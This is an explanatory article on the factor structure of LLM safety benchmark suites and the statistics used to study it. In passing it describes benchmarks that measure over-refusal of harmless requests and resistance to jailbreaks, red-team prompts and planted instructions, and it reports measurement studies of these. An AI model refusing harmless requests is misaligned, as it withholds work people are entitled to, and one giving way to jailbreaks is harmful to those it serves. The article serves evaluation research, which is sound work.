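# The factor structure of trustworthiness and safety benchmark suites for language models

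## What does it mean to ask for the factor structure of a safety suite?

A safety or trustworthiness benchmark suite is a set of tests run on the same language models and reported together, usually under named dimensions such as toxicity, bias, truthfulness, privacy and robustness. Each name stands for a construct, the attribute that a score is meant to measure. Many suites also average their results into one number per model. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that psychologists developed for mental tests. It uses the correlations between scores to infer a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced them. Asking for the factor structure of a safety suite means asking how many factors underlie its scores and whether they match the suite's named dimensions.

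### Three suites and their dimensions

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight "perspectives". These are toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness: to text that an attacker has altered, to inputs unlike the training data, and to misleading worked examples in the prompt. For toxicity, the model continues a piece of text and an automatic scorer, Perspective API, rates the result. For stereotype bias, the model agrees or disagrees with statements that stereotype a demographic group. One privacy test checks whether the model reveals real email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails that was probably in its training data. In the ethics test, the model judges whether an action was wrong, and the fairness test compares the model's predictions about people from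 different groups.

Each perspective has its own formula for converting results into a score out of 100. The stereotype score is an unweighted average over three kinds of instruction to the model, one neutral and two meant to make it less restrained. The privacy score weights its three tests at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Wang and colleagues reported the eight scores side by side, without combining them.

In *TrustLLM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues reviewed 600 papers and identified eight dimensions of trustworthiness. They built tests for six of them (truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics) and ran 16 models on more than 30 datasets. Truthfulness covers invented facts and sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Safety covers jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), toxicity, misuse and "exaggerated safety", which is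 the refusal of harmless requests. The summary chart ranks the models on each task separately, but later users of the suite have averaged scores across tasks. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) averaged the tasks within each of four dimensions, then averaged the four results. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 64.9 and the larger Qwen2.5-7B scores 55.2. The gap comes entirely from fairness, where the small model scores 71.8 and the larger one 28.3. On the average of the other three dimensions, the larger model is slightly ahead, by 64.1 to 62.6.

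*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, uses five existing benchmarks to cover six risks that appear in developers' acceptable-use policies: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

- BBQ asks multiple-choice questions about social groups. In one, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say who planted the bomb or answer that it does not know.
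- SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 short and plainly dangerous requests.
- HarmBench contains harmful requests of many kinds, and its makers designed it to test jailbreaks.
- AnthropicRedTeam reuses conversations in which testers tried to draw harmful replies out of a model.
- XSTest mixes harmful requests with innocent ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Docker process (a running piece of software).

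BBQ is scored against an answer key. For the other four benchmarks, two language models rate each response, and the score is the mean of their ratings. The overall HELM Safety score is the mean of the five benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmarks do not correspond one-to-one with risks, since four of the five touch on violence. The whole HELM project entered maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, by which time the safety leaderboard covered 81 models.

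The designers of these suites divided the field in different ways. Toxicity is its own dimension in DecodingTrust but part of safety in TrustLLM. DecodingTrust separates stereotype bias from fairness, while TrustLLM puts stereotypes under fairness. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is part of safety in TrustLLM but has its own heading in the *aiXamine* platform (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), alongside code security and hallucination. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses five aspects for models that also read images, all taken from earlier literature on text models. Old divisions also persist when later work reuses prompts. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) draws on DecodingTrust's prompts for several of its six dimensions.

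These lists sort the things that people worry about, and people can reasonably sort their worries in more than one way. The models' scores may not fall into the same groups. Models that avoid toxic text may also tend to protect private data, in which case the two headings record one difference between models twice. Or scores on two tests under one heading may be almost uncorrelated. Factor analysis uses the correlations between scores across models to identify which tests group together.

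### From a table of scores to a correlation matrix

The raw material is a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark or dimension. DecodingTrust supplies a small one. Here are four of its eight columns, with higher scores always meaning better behaviour:

| Model | Toxicity | Adversarial robustness | Out-of-distribution robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 80.0 | 51.0 | 75.7 | 100.0 |
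| Vicuna 7B | 28.0 | 52.2 | 59.1 | 85.5 |
| Alpaca 7B | 22.0 | 46.4 | 51.8 | 92.6 |
| MPT 7B | 40.0 | 46.2 | 64.3 | 100.0 |
| Falcon 7B | 39.0 | 44.0 | 51.5 | 100.0 |
| RedPajama 7B Instruct | 18.0 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.0 | 56.7 | 73.6 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4 | 41.0 | 64.0 | 87.6 | 63.7 |

The first step is to put the columns on a common scale. Subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation, and every column then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between two columns is the average, over models, of the product of their standardised scores. It runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that models high on one column are high on the other, and a value near 0 means that one column gives no linear help in predicting the other. (Some studies correlate the models' ranks instead, which makes the result less sensitive to one extreme score.)

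In this table, the two robustness columns correlate at 0.88, toxicity and adversarial robustness at only 0.28, and adversarial robustness and fairness at −0.94. The more robust models therefore look less fair, partly because of how fairness is scored. The score measures how evenly a model's predictions fall across groups, so a model that gives everybody the same answer gets 100. Wang and colleagues warn that a high fairness score also indicates weaker prediction. Eight models are far too few for these correlations to be reliable, and the two GPT models account for most of the negative correlation.

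The correlation matrix lists the correlation of every column with every other. It has 1s down the diagonal, because each column correlates perfectly with itself, and it is symmetric. DecodingTrust's eight dimensions have 28 distinct pairs, and 56 benchmarks have 1,540. Even 28 correlations are hard to take in at a glance, so the next step is to compress the matrix.

### Eigenvalues and components

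In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as columns. The variance of each component is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, so multiplying the matrix by the component's weights gives the same weights scaled by that number. Each standardised column has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues always add up to the number of columns. Four uncorrelated benchmarks would give four eigenvalues of 1.

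Suppose four benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.6. The first component weights all four equally. Its eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the correlation matrix, 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.8, so it accounts for 2.8 out of 4, or 70%, of the variance. The other three components are contrasts between benchmarks, such as the first minus the second. Each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so none of them stands out.

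For the second example, let the first two benchmarks correlate at 0.8, the last two also at 0.8, and every other pair at 0.1. Equal weights now give an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.0. The contrast between the first pair and the second gives 1 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.6. The difference within each pair gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so this eigenvalue occurs twice. The first two components account for 90% of the variance, which suggests two factors. Real matrices rarely separate this clearly, and deciding how many factors to keep takes formal rules.

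In the second example, the first component weights all four benchmarks equally and in the same direction, and it accounts for half of the variance. Someone who looked only at that component could conclude that there is a general safety factor, although the two pairs of benchmarks have hardly anything in common. The first component has weights of the same sign whenever all the correlations in a matrix are positive. Such a component is therefore weak evidence of a general factor, and the later eigenvalues matter as much as the first.

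### Factors and loadings

People often use "component" and "factor" as if they were the same, and in many datasets the two lead to similar pictures. They answer different questions, though. A component summarises the scores and takes in everything that is in them, including whatever is peculiar to one benchmark: its wording, the habits of its judge, plain luck. A factor is a hypothesis about why the scores move together. In the simplest version, with one factor, the hypothesis is

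$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j F_i + e_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the standardised score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, $F_i$ is the model's position on the factor, and $e_{ij}$ is a remainder that belongs to that benchmark alone. The number $\lambda_j$ is the loading. It expresses how strongly, and in which direction, the benchmark's score follows the factor.

If this model holds, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. In the first example, every correlation is 0.6, so every loading is the square root of 0.6, about 0.77. The factor accounts for 60% of the variance in each benchmark, and the other 40% is unique to that benchmark. The first principal component accounted for 70%. The extra ten points are unique variance that the weighted sum includes along with the shared variance. Papers also report loadings for components, meaning the correlation of each benchmark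 with the component, and these are higher for the same reason (0.84 here, compared with 0.77 for the factor).

Two safety benchmarks can load on the same factor with opposite signs, even when a higher score is better on both. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight benchmarks and found HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, at one end of a factor and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, at the other. The number of factors can also depend on the method. Using a standard check that compares the eigenvalues with those from random data, they kept three factors with factor analysis and two with principal components.

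When a solution has more than one factor, different sets of loadings can fit the same correlations equally well. In the second example, one solution gives each pair its own factor, with loadings of 0.89, and lets the two factors correlate at 0.125. Another has a general factor on which all four benchmarks load at 0.67, plus a second factor on which the first pair loads at +0.59 and the second at −0.59. Both reproduce every correlation in the matrix exactly. Statisticians call moving from one solution to the other "rotation". Analysts usually choose the rotation in which each benchmark loads mainly on one factor because it is easier to read, although it fits the data no better. A report of "two separate factors" and a report of "a general factor and a contrast" may therefore describe the same correlations, so it is worth checking the rotation before treating them as a disagreement.

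### Convergent and discriminant validity

If two factors emerge, the next step is to work out what they represent. Psychologists have relied since 1959 on two ideas from Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske to do this. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree, so two tests of bias should correlate strongly. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs are distinct, so a test of bias should correlate less with a test of truthfulness than with another test of bias. In Campbell and Fiske's own design, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, researchers measure every construct by every method and compare the correlations.

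The second example shows why constructs should be crossed with methods. Suppose the four benchmarks test bias and truthfulness, each once by multiple choice and once by free responses that a judge labels. If the two bias tests correlate at 0.8, the two truthfulness tests do the same, and every other pair correlates at 0.1, then the suite has measured two constructs well. But if the strong pairs are instead the two multiple-choice tests and the two free-response tests, the two factors are answer formats, even though the matrix contains the same numbers and has the same eigenvalues. Variation that comes from how something is measured is called method variance. It cannot be detected from the eigenvalues alone, without knowing which construct and method each column represents.

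Existing suites do not cross constructs with methods. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea by grouping 56 benchmarks according to the concept each claims to measure, then testing whether the rankings of 53 models agree more within groups than between them. Accuracy on BBQ, the bias test in HELM Safety, followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. Such checks matter because published benchmarks often link scores only weakly to constructs. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found recurring problems in how the benchmarks define what they measure, choose tasks and compute scores.

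### Below the benchmark score: item response theory

So far each benchmark has been a single column. But a benchmark score is itself an average over hundreds of prompts, or items, and the same question applies one level down: do the items in one benchmark measure one thing? Correlating pass/fail items directly causes trouble, because two items can look unrelated merely because one is easy and the other hard. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by modelling each response. In its two-parameter form, the probability that model $i$ passes item $j$ is

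$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The formula subtracts the item's difficulty $b_j$ from the model's latent level $\theta_i$, multiplies the difference by the item's discrimination $a_j$, and converts the result into a probability of passing between 0 and 1. A model whose level equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. Discrimination sets how sharply the probability changes around that point. A model one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time if the discrimination is 2, and 62% if it is 0.5. Discrimination plays much the same role for an item as a loading does for a benchmark.

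The theory developed around school tests, and its users still call $\theta$ "ability". That word can mislead for safety benchmarks, where a pass is whatever response the benchmark rewards. A high $\theta$ reflects frequent refusals on HarmBench but frequent answers on OR-Bench-Hard.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the formula as a first stage. They fitted it separately to each of their eight benchmarks, which gave every model eight latent levels, and then ran a factor analysis on the resulting table. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, stayed at the level of items. They gave each model several latent levels at once and replaced the single term inside the brackets with a sum,

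$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{jk}(\theta_{ik} - b_{jk})\Big)$$

in which $d$ is the number of dimensions. If $d = 1$ predicts unseen responses about as well as larger values, one construct may be enough to explain the benchmark. If it predicts them much worse, the benchmark's score blends several things.

### The unit of analysis is the model

Factor analysis of a safety suite correlates benchmark scores across language models, just as psychologists correlate test scores across people. The correlations, eigenvalues and loadings therefore all describe how models differ from one another, and a factor is a pattern in those differences rather than a part inside any model. Two scores can rise together across models because developers with large safety teams work on both problems, even if they use separate methods and nothing within any single network connects the two. A mechanism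 that is equally strong in every network contributes nothing to the correlations.

Items that every model passes drop out for the same reason. In the simplest IRT model, the information an item gives about a model is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the model's chance of passing the item (Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Efficiency*). That is 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $P$ is 0.99. Current suites contain many items that models almost always pass. Stewart and colleagues found that the 81 models on HELM Safety had mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench. Only HarmBench varied enough for them to analyse. These results depend on the models as well as the benchmarks, so SimpleSafetyTests might still separate a weaker set of models quite well.

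## How many factors can a few dozen related models support?

Because factor analysis of a safety suite compares models, the sample size is the number of models, however many prompts each one answers. Studies of human tests often have thousands of test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues believe theirs is the largest psychometric study of safety benchmarks so far, but only 134 of its 192 models had complete enough data for the factor analysis. Many other studies have a few dozen models or fewer.

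### How far a correlation can stray by chance

Suppose that two benchmarks are unrelated and a researcher correlates their scores across $n$ models. The result will rarely be exactly 0. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that shows how far from 0 it is likely to fall:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

For a correlation $r$ from $n$ independent models, $z$ follows a roughly normal distribution with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. With 7 models the standard error is 0.5, so 95% of the results have a $z$ within 0.98 of zero, which converts back to a correlation of plus or minus 0.75. With 18 models the range is plus or minus 0.47, and with 134 it is plus or minus 0.17. (Rank correlations vary slightly more.)

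In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In R-Judge, a model reads a record of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. The score they used was the share of harmless records that the model correctly cleared. In AgentHarm, a model is given tools and a harmful task with several steps, and it scores higher the less of the task it completes. The rank correlation between the two scores was +0.02 across 18 models, but it had been −0.64 in an early panel of seven. The early result looked like a trade-off, which was plausible because a model wary enough to turn down harmful tasks might also see danger in harmless records.

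Fisher's formula gives the first result, from seven models, a 95% interval of −0.94 to +0.22, which includes zero. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, and a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as expected by chance alone. The later figure is also imprecise, with an interval from roughly −0.45 to +0.48, so a moderate trade-off could still exist. The study's correlation between the R-Judge score and MMLU (a test of general knowledge) shrank in a similar way, from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for 20.

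A suite has many pairs of dimensions that could correlate by chance. With the eight models in DecodingTrust's table, about six of the 28 correlations between dimensions would on average reach 0.5 in absolute value even if no two dimensions were related.

### Comparing eigenvalues with random data

Errors in the correlations cause errors in the eigenvalues. If the benchmarks are unrelated, every eigenvalue of their correlation matrix should be 1, but chance correlations push some above 1 and others below it, and the first component captures the largest accidental pattern. A rule that keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1 will therefore keep some noise.

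Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, corrects for this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real one, and computes their eigenvalues. The threshold for each real eigenvalue is the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. Starting with the largest, the analyst keeps factors until an eigenvalue falls below its threshold.

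Wang and colleagues applied parallel analysis to 18 models and five columns: R-Judge, AgentHarm, a benchmark of resistance to planted instructions called InjecAgent, and two knowledge tests. They first shuffled each column separately, which destroys any real relation between them. The first eigenvalue still had a median of 1.71, or 34% of the variance, and the threshold from parallel analysis was 2.18, or 44%. In the real data, the first component explained 48.7% of the variance with ordinary correlations and 40.8% with rank correlations. The rank figure corresponds to an eigenvalue of 2.04, which is below the threshold, so parallel analysis kept no factors in that version. Both versions would have met the rule of thumb the researchers had set beforehand, that the first component should explain at least 40% of the variance.

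Keeping zero factors shows that 18 models are too few to distinguish what the benchmarks have in common from noise, not that the benchmarks have nothing in common. Wang and colleagues therefore made no claim about underlying factors.

### Fit, prediction and the eigenvalue ratio

Other rules start by fitting a model with a chosen number of factors. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how badly the fitted model reproduces the observed correlations:

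$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\max(\chi^2 - df,\ 0)}{df\,(n-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures the total mismatch, and $df$, the degrees of freedom, is the number of correlations minus the number of loadings that can vary freely. If the model is right, $\chi^2$ is about as large as $df$ and the RMSEA is close to 0. By convention, an RMSEA up to about 0.06 counts as a close fit.

The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the fitted model with a baseline in which no two benchmarks correlate:

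$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}$$

The subscript 0 marks the baseline's values. A CFI of 0.95, the usual cutoff for an acceptable fit, means that the factors remove 95% of the baseline's excess mismatch.

Extra factors always bring the fitted correlations closer to the observed ones, even when they only fit noise. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) therefore charge for each parameter. With $k$ parameters and likelihood $L$, the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed responses,

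$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L, \qquad \text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

and lower is better. With 134 models, $\ln n$ is 4.9, so a parameter costs almost two and a half times as much under BIC as under AIC. Held-out prediction avoids setting a price. The analyst estimates the factors on some of the data and checks how well they predict the rest.

The simplest rule uses the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, treated a ratio above 3 as sufficient evidence of a single dimension. They found ratios of 7.37 on MultiJail and 3.31 on XSafety, two sets of multilingual harmful prompts, and called the second ratio borderline. For comparison, the two made-up matrices in the previous section have ratios of 7 and 1.25.

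The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second can miss factors that other rules would detect. Suppose 12 benchmarks fall into three groups of four, with correlations of 0.8 within groups and 0.5 between them. The first eigenvalue is 7.4, the next two are 1.4 each, and the other nine are 0.2 each. The ratio is 5.3, which suggests one dimension. With thousands of models, parallel analysis of the same matrix would keep three components, because random eigenvalues would all lie close to 1. It would keep only one with 18 models, because the second random eigenvalue would be well above 1.4.

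### One set of models, several answers

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied most of these rules to the same 134 models. They ran some analyses on each model's eight latent levels and others on the 5,055 individual items, where they tried one to four dimensions.

| Rule | Data | Number of factors favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis, principal components | 8 benchmarks | 2 |
| Parallel analysis, factor analysis | 8 benchmarks | 3 |
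| CFI of at least 0.95 | 8 benchmarks | 3 |
| RMSEA below 0.06 | 8 benchmarks | None of the solutions passes |
| BIC | 5,055 items | 2 |
| AIC | 5,055 items | 4, the most they tried |
| Held-out likelihood | 5,055 items | 4, the most they tried |
| Parallel analysis with shuffled items | 5,055 items | At most 22 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each rule penalises. The CFI rose from 0.88 with two factors to 0.97 with three, passing its cutoff of 0.95. The RMSEA was 0.32 with one factor and improved with every factor added, but it never reached its cutoff. RMSEA divides the remaining mismatch by the degrees of freedom, which are few here because eight benchmarks have only 28 correlations. A one-factor model leaves 20 degrees of freedom and a three-factor model leaves 7.

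In the item-level analysis, AIC kept improving because each new dimension adds about 5,000 parameters, which can absorb a lot of noise from 134 models. BIC penalizes extra parameters more heavily and stopped at two dimensions. The held-out likelihood, computed on models whose responses were not used to estimate the item parameters, rose by 14,718 log units with the second dimension, 6,794 with the third and 2,286 with the fourth. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took the flattening as support for about three dimensions, but where a curve flattens is a matter of judgement. They regard "at least two" as the robust result and the third factor as a useful description. That seems right given the table, since every rule that settled on a number chose at least two.

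Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat 22 factors only as an upper bound, because shuffling is known to overcount when items far outnumber models. Thousands of items measured on 134 models contain many accidental patterns. Estimates for single items are also less reliable. The researchers split the models in half and picked the 25 HarmBench items that best separated the models in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 38% of their discrimination. Statistical priors that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised the figure to 76%.

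### Confirmatory factor analysis of a leaderboard

The methods so far are exploratory, meaning that any benchmark can load on any factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides beforehand which items may load on which factors, then tests whether the correlations this structure implies match the data. It suits benchmark suites because their headings are already a hypothesis about which items belong together.

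The largest application so far concerns capability rather than safety. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. They compared six factor structures, including one general factor, six uncorrelated benchmark factors and six correlated ones. In a standard "bifactor" model, every item loads on a general factor and on a factor for its own benchmark, and all the factors are uncorrelated. The most flexible structure they compared was a bifactor model that allowed the benchmark factors to correlate. The full item pool was too large to fit the models to, so they repeated the comparison on 400 random samples of items.

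Even with thousands of models, the rules disagreed. Five of the six structures had a median RMSEA of 0.06 or lower, and none came near a CFI of 0.95:

| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

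(The sixth structure, in which a general factor acts through the benchmark factors, had an RMSEA of 0.05, a CFI of 0.76 and an AUC of 0.89.)

RMSEA and CFI can diverge like this when there are many items. Thirty items have 435 correlations, and a one-factor model leaves 405 degrees of freedom. RMSEA averages the misfit over those degrees of freedom, so it can be small even when the total misfit is not. CFI compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline model with no correlations. If single items correlate weakly, the baseline's misfit is small, and a modest misfit in the one-factor model is a large share of it. Hardy and colleagues add that the usual cutoffs come from simulations with 200 to 500 test-takers and fewer than 30 variables. A panel of 18 models and a leaderboard of 4,000 are both outside that sample range.

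The last column of the table measures prediction by AUC, which is the chance that a structure gives a higher predicted probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork. The most flexible structure had the best RMSEA, CFI, AIC and BIC, but it predicted held-out answers only slightly better than guesswork. Hardy and colleagues preferred the plain bifactor model, partly for this reason. They also shuffled the labels that assign items to benchmarks and found that flexible structures could still fit well, so a good fit is weak evidence that a suite's headings are right. In human data, though, the bifactor model tends to exaggerate the general factor.

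### Models that are nearly copies

These rules all assume that the rows of the table are independent, but language models often aren't. Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues warn that this makes results look more precise than they are and biases the factor structure towards the largest model families. They allowed for this dependence in their later analyses of model size, but their confirmatory factor analysis resampled items rather than models.

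The multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues is the clearest example of repeated rows. Its 61 test-takers are 16 base models, each run at up to four settings that control how randomly the model picks its next word. The settings hardly affected the estimated safety levels, and 99.7% of the variance in those levels lay between base models. A standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of rows by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of rows per cluster and $\rho$ is the share of variance between clusters. With $m = 3.8$ and $\rho = 0.997$, the 61 rows provide about as much information on overall safety as 16 independent rows. The chance range for a correlation near zero therefore grows from plus or minus 0.25 to plus or minus 0.50.

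Copies can make parallel analysis retain too many factors. If a researcher enters every model four times, the correlations and eigenvalues stay the same, but the random tables now have four times as many rows, so their eigenvalues lie closer to 1 and the thresholds fall. Noise that would have failed the test with 16 rows can pass it with 64. Zhang and colleagues refit their item response model to the 16 base models at one setting each, and the ranking by safety level barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.993). This supports the ranking but does not establish how many dimensions there are.

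Models from one developer can also behave like a cluster, because they tend to share training data and safety methods. The 18 models in the agent study came from eight developers. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which was +0.02 with all 18 models, ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. The first component's apparent contrast between two kinds of safety depended heavily on Meta's three models. AgentHarm loaded on the opposite side from the other four columns, but on the same side when those three models were removed. Two of them, both from the Llama 3.1 series, scored 0.89 and 0.78 on AgentHarm but only 0.04 and 0.11 on R-Judge.

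Resampling whole developers instead of single models gives a more realistic margin of error. The agent study's largest correlation after adjusting for knowledge scores was 0.72, between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. If the 19 models were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.9. Wang and colleagues resampled developers and got 0.17 to 0.97. Larger panels need the same treatment because they also include related models. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 of the 192 models are from Alibaba's Qwen family, and two catalogue entries appeared to be the same model under different names.

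### Ceilings and single runs

When nearly every model passes a benchmark, the scores vary too little to correlate strongly with other scores, so the benchmark can look more distinct from others than it is. In the agent study, every model refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. On a jailbreak test with a single role-play template, 11 of 22 models refused every request and tied for first. Wang and colleagues then averaged over three templates, which removed the ties at the top and raised the test's adjusted correlation with AgentHarm from 0.50 to the 0.72 mentioned above.

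Randomness in the responses has a similar effect. A model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, and a study that records one response per prompt treats that chance result as the model's usual behaviour. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by simulating pass/fail data with exactly one true factor. The first component explained only 24% of the variance with one sample per prompt, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty. Their real study used ten samples per prompt, for a total of 1.9 million responses.

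Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figures. If two prompts correlate at $r$ on single runs and everything they don't share is run-to-run noise, then averages over $k$ runs correlate at

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.24$, this gives 0.76 for ten runs and 0.90 for thirty. A small first component in single-run, item-level data is therefore poor evidence against a general factor.

The problem is milder for whole benchmarks, because a score averages over many prompts. Wang and colleagues ran each benchmark once per model, and random halves of the items in their main safety benchmarks ranked the models almost identically, but splitting one run in half cannot reveal changes between runs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per item with the randomness setting at zero, then repeated part of the collection for 16 models. A typical model's pass/fail results changed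 on 2.8% of items in Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, and on 25% of items in TruthfulQA, where an automatic scorer compares answers with reference texts. One commercially hosted model's results changed on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items over two months, far more than ordinary variation could explain, which suggests that the model behind the name had changed.

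## Does one general safety factor emerge?

Results published in 2026 conflict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two factors in a suite of eight benchmarks, and Stewart and colleagues found more than one dimension within HarmBench alone. Zhang and colleagues, working with harmful prompts in ten languages, concluded that safety is mainly one dimension. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden reported a single general factor across 37 kinds of behaviour.

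The four studies agree more than they appear to. In all of them, one dimension accounts for much of the difference between models, and models that refuse one type of harmful request tend to refuse others. The studies differ in how much remaining structure they require before rejecting a single factor. A stricter test is whether every safety benchmark loads on the shared factor in the same direction, and in the largest of these datasets, some clearly do not.

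### Eight benchmarks and 134 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested models ranging from small open ones with a billion parameters to large commercial systems. They extracted three factors from the latent levels of 134 of these models on eight benchmarks, and called the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Items kept | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
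| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests written in unusual styles | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | 1,318 | Refusal strictness (opposite end) |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | 802 | Truthfulness |
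| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests whose harm depends on context | 200 | Contextual harm |

One factor explains 47% of the variance in the models' latent levels, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. The eight standardised columns have a total variance of 8, so the second factor adds about 1.8 units and the third only 0.6, which is less than the variance of a single benchmark.

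The researchers trust the second factor more than the third because it is more distinct from the first, refusal strictness. In the first factor, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate with OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer define the second factor and correlate at 0.52, and this factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01). AdvBench and Health-ORSC define the third and correlate at 0.58, but this factor correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65. The main reason to keep the third factor separate is that AdvBench and Health-ORSC lack the strong negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard.

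These results count against a general safety factor, on which all eight benchmarks would load in the same direction. The 28 correlations between benchmarks average only 0.10, and some are negative, such as the −0.56 between AHB and TruthfulQA. Weighting all eight benchmarks equally would capture about 1 + 7 × 0.10 = 1.7 of the 8 units of variance, or 21%. The one-factor solution reaches 47% largely because it can give benchmarks such as OR-Bench-Hard a negative loading. A model that scores high on that factor refuses often, including when it shouldn't.

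The factor names don't fully match their benchmarks. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, as HarmBench does, but it is grouped with TruthfulQA under "truthfulness". "Contextual harm" covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC but describes only Health-ORSC, because AdvBench is also an ordinary test of refusing harmful requests. The two do share a scoring method, in which a program checks the responses for set phrases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say in their plain-language account of the study that they chose the names by looking over the loadings and that the names could use more validation.

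Estimating one level per benchmark also assumes that each item rewards only one ability. If some harmful requests also reward truthfulness, the benchmark's level blends the two abilities, which could distort the factors built on those levels. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore fitted a second set of models directly to the 5,055 items that still separated the 134 models, and let any item load on any dimension. As the previous section described, two dimensions predicted the responses of unseen models far better than one, with smaller gains after that. Even when they allowed only one dimension, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench loaded on it at 0.92 and 0.90 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64, so the two-stage method did not create the opposition between refusing and answering.

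### Several dimensions inside HarmBench

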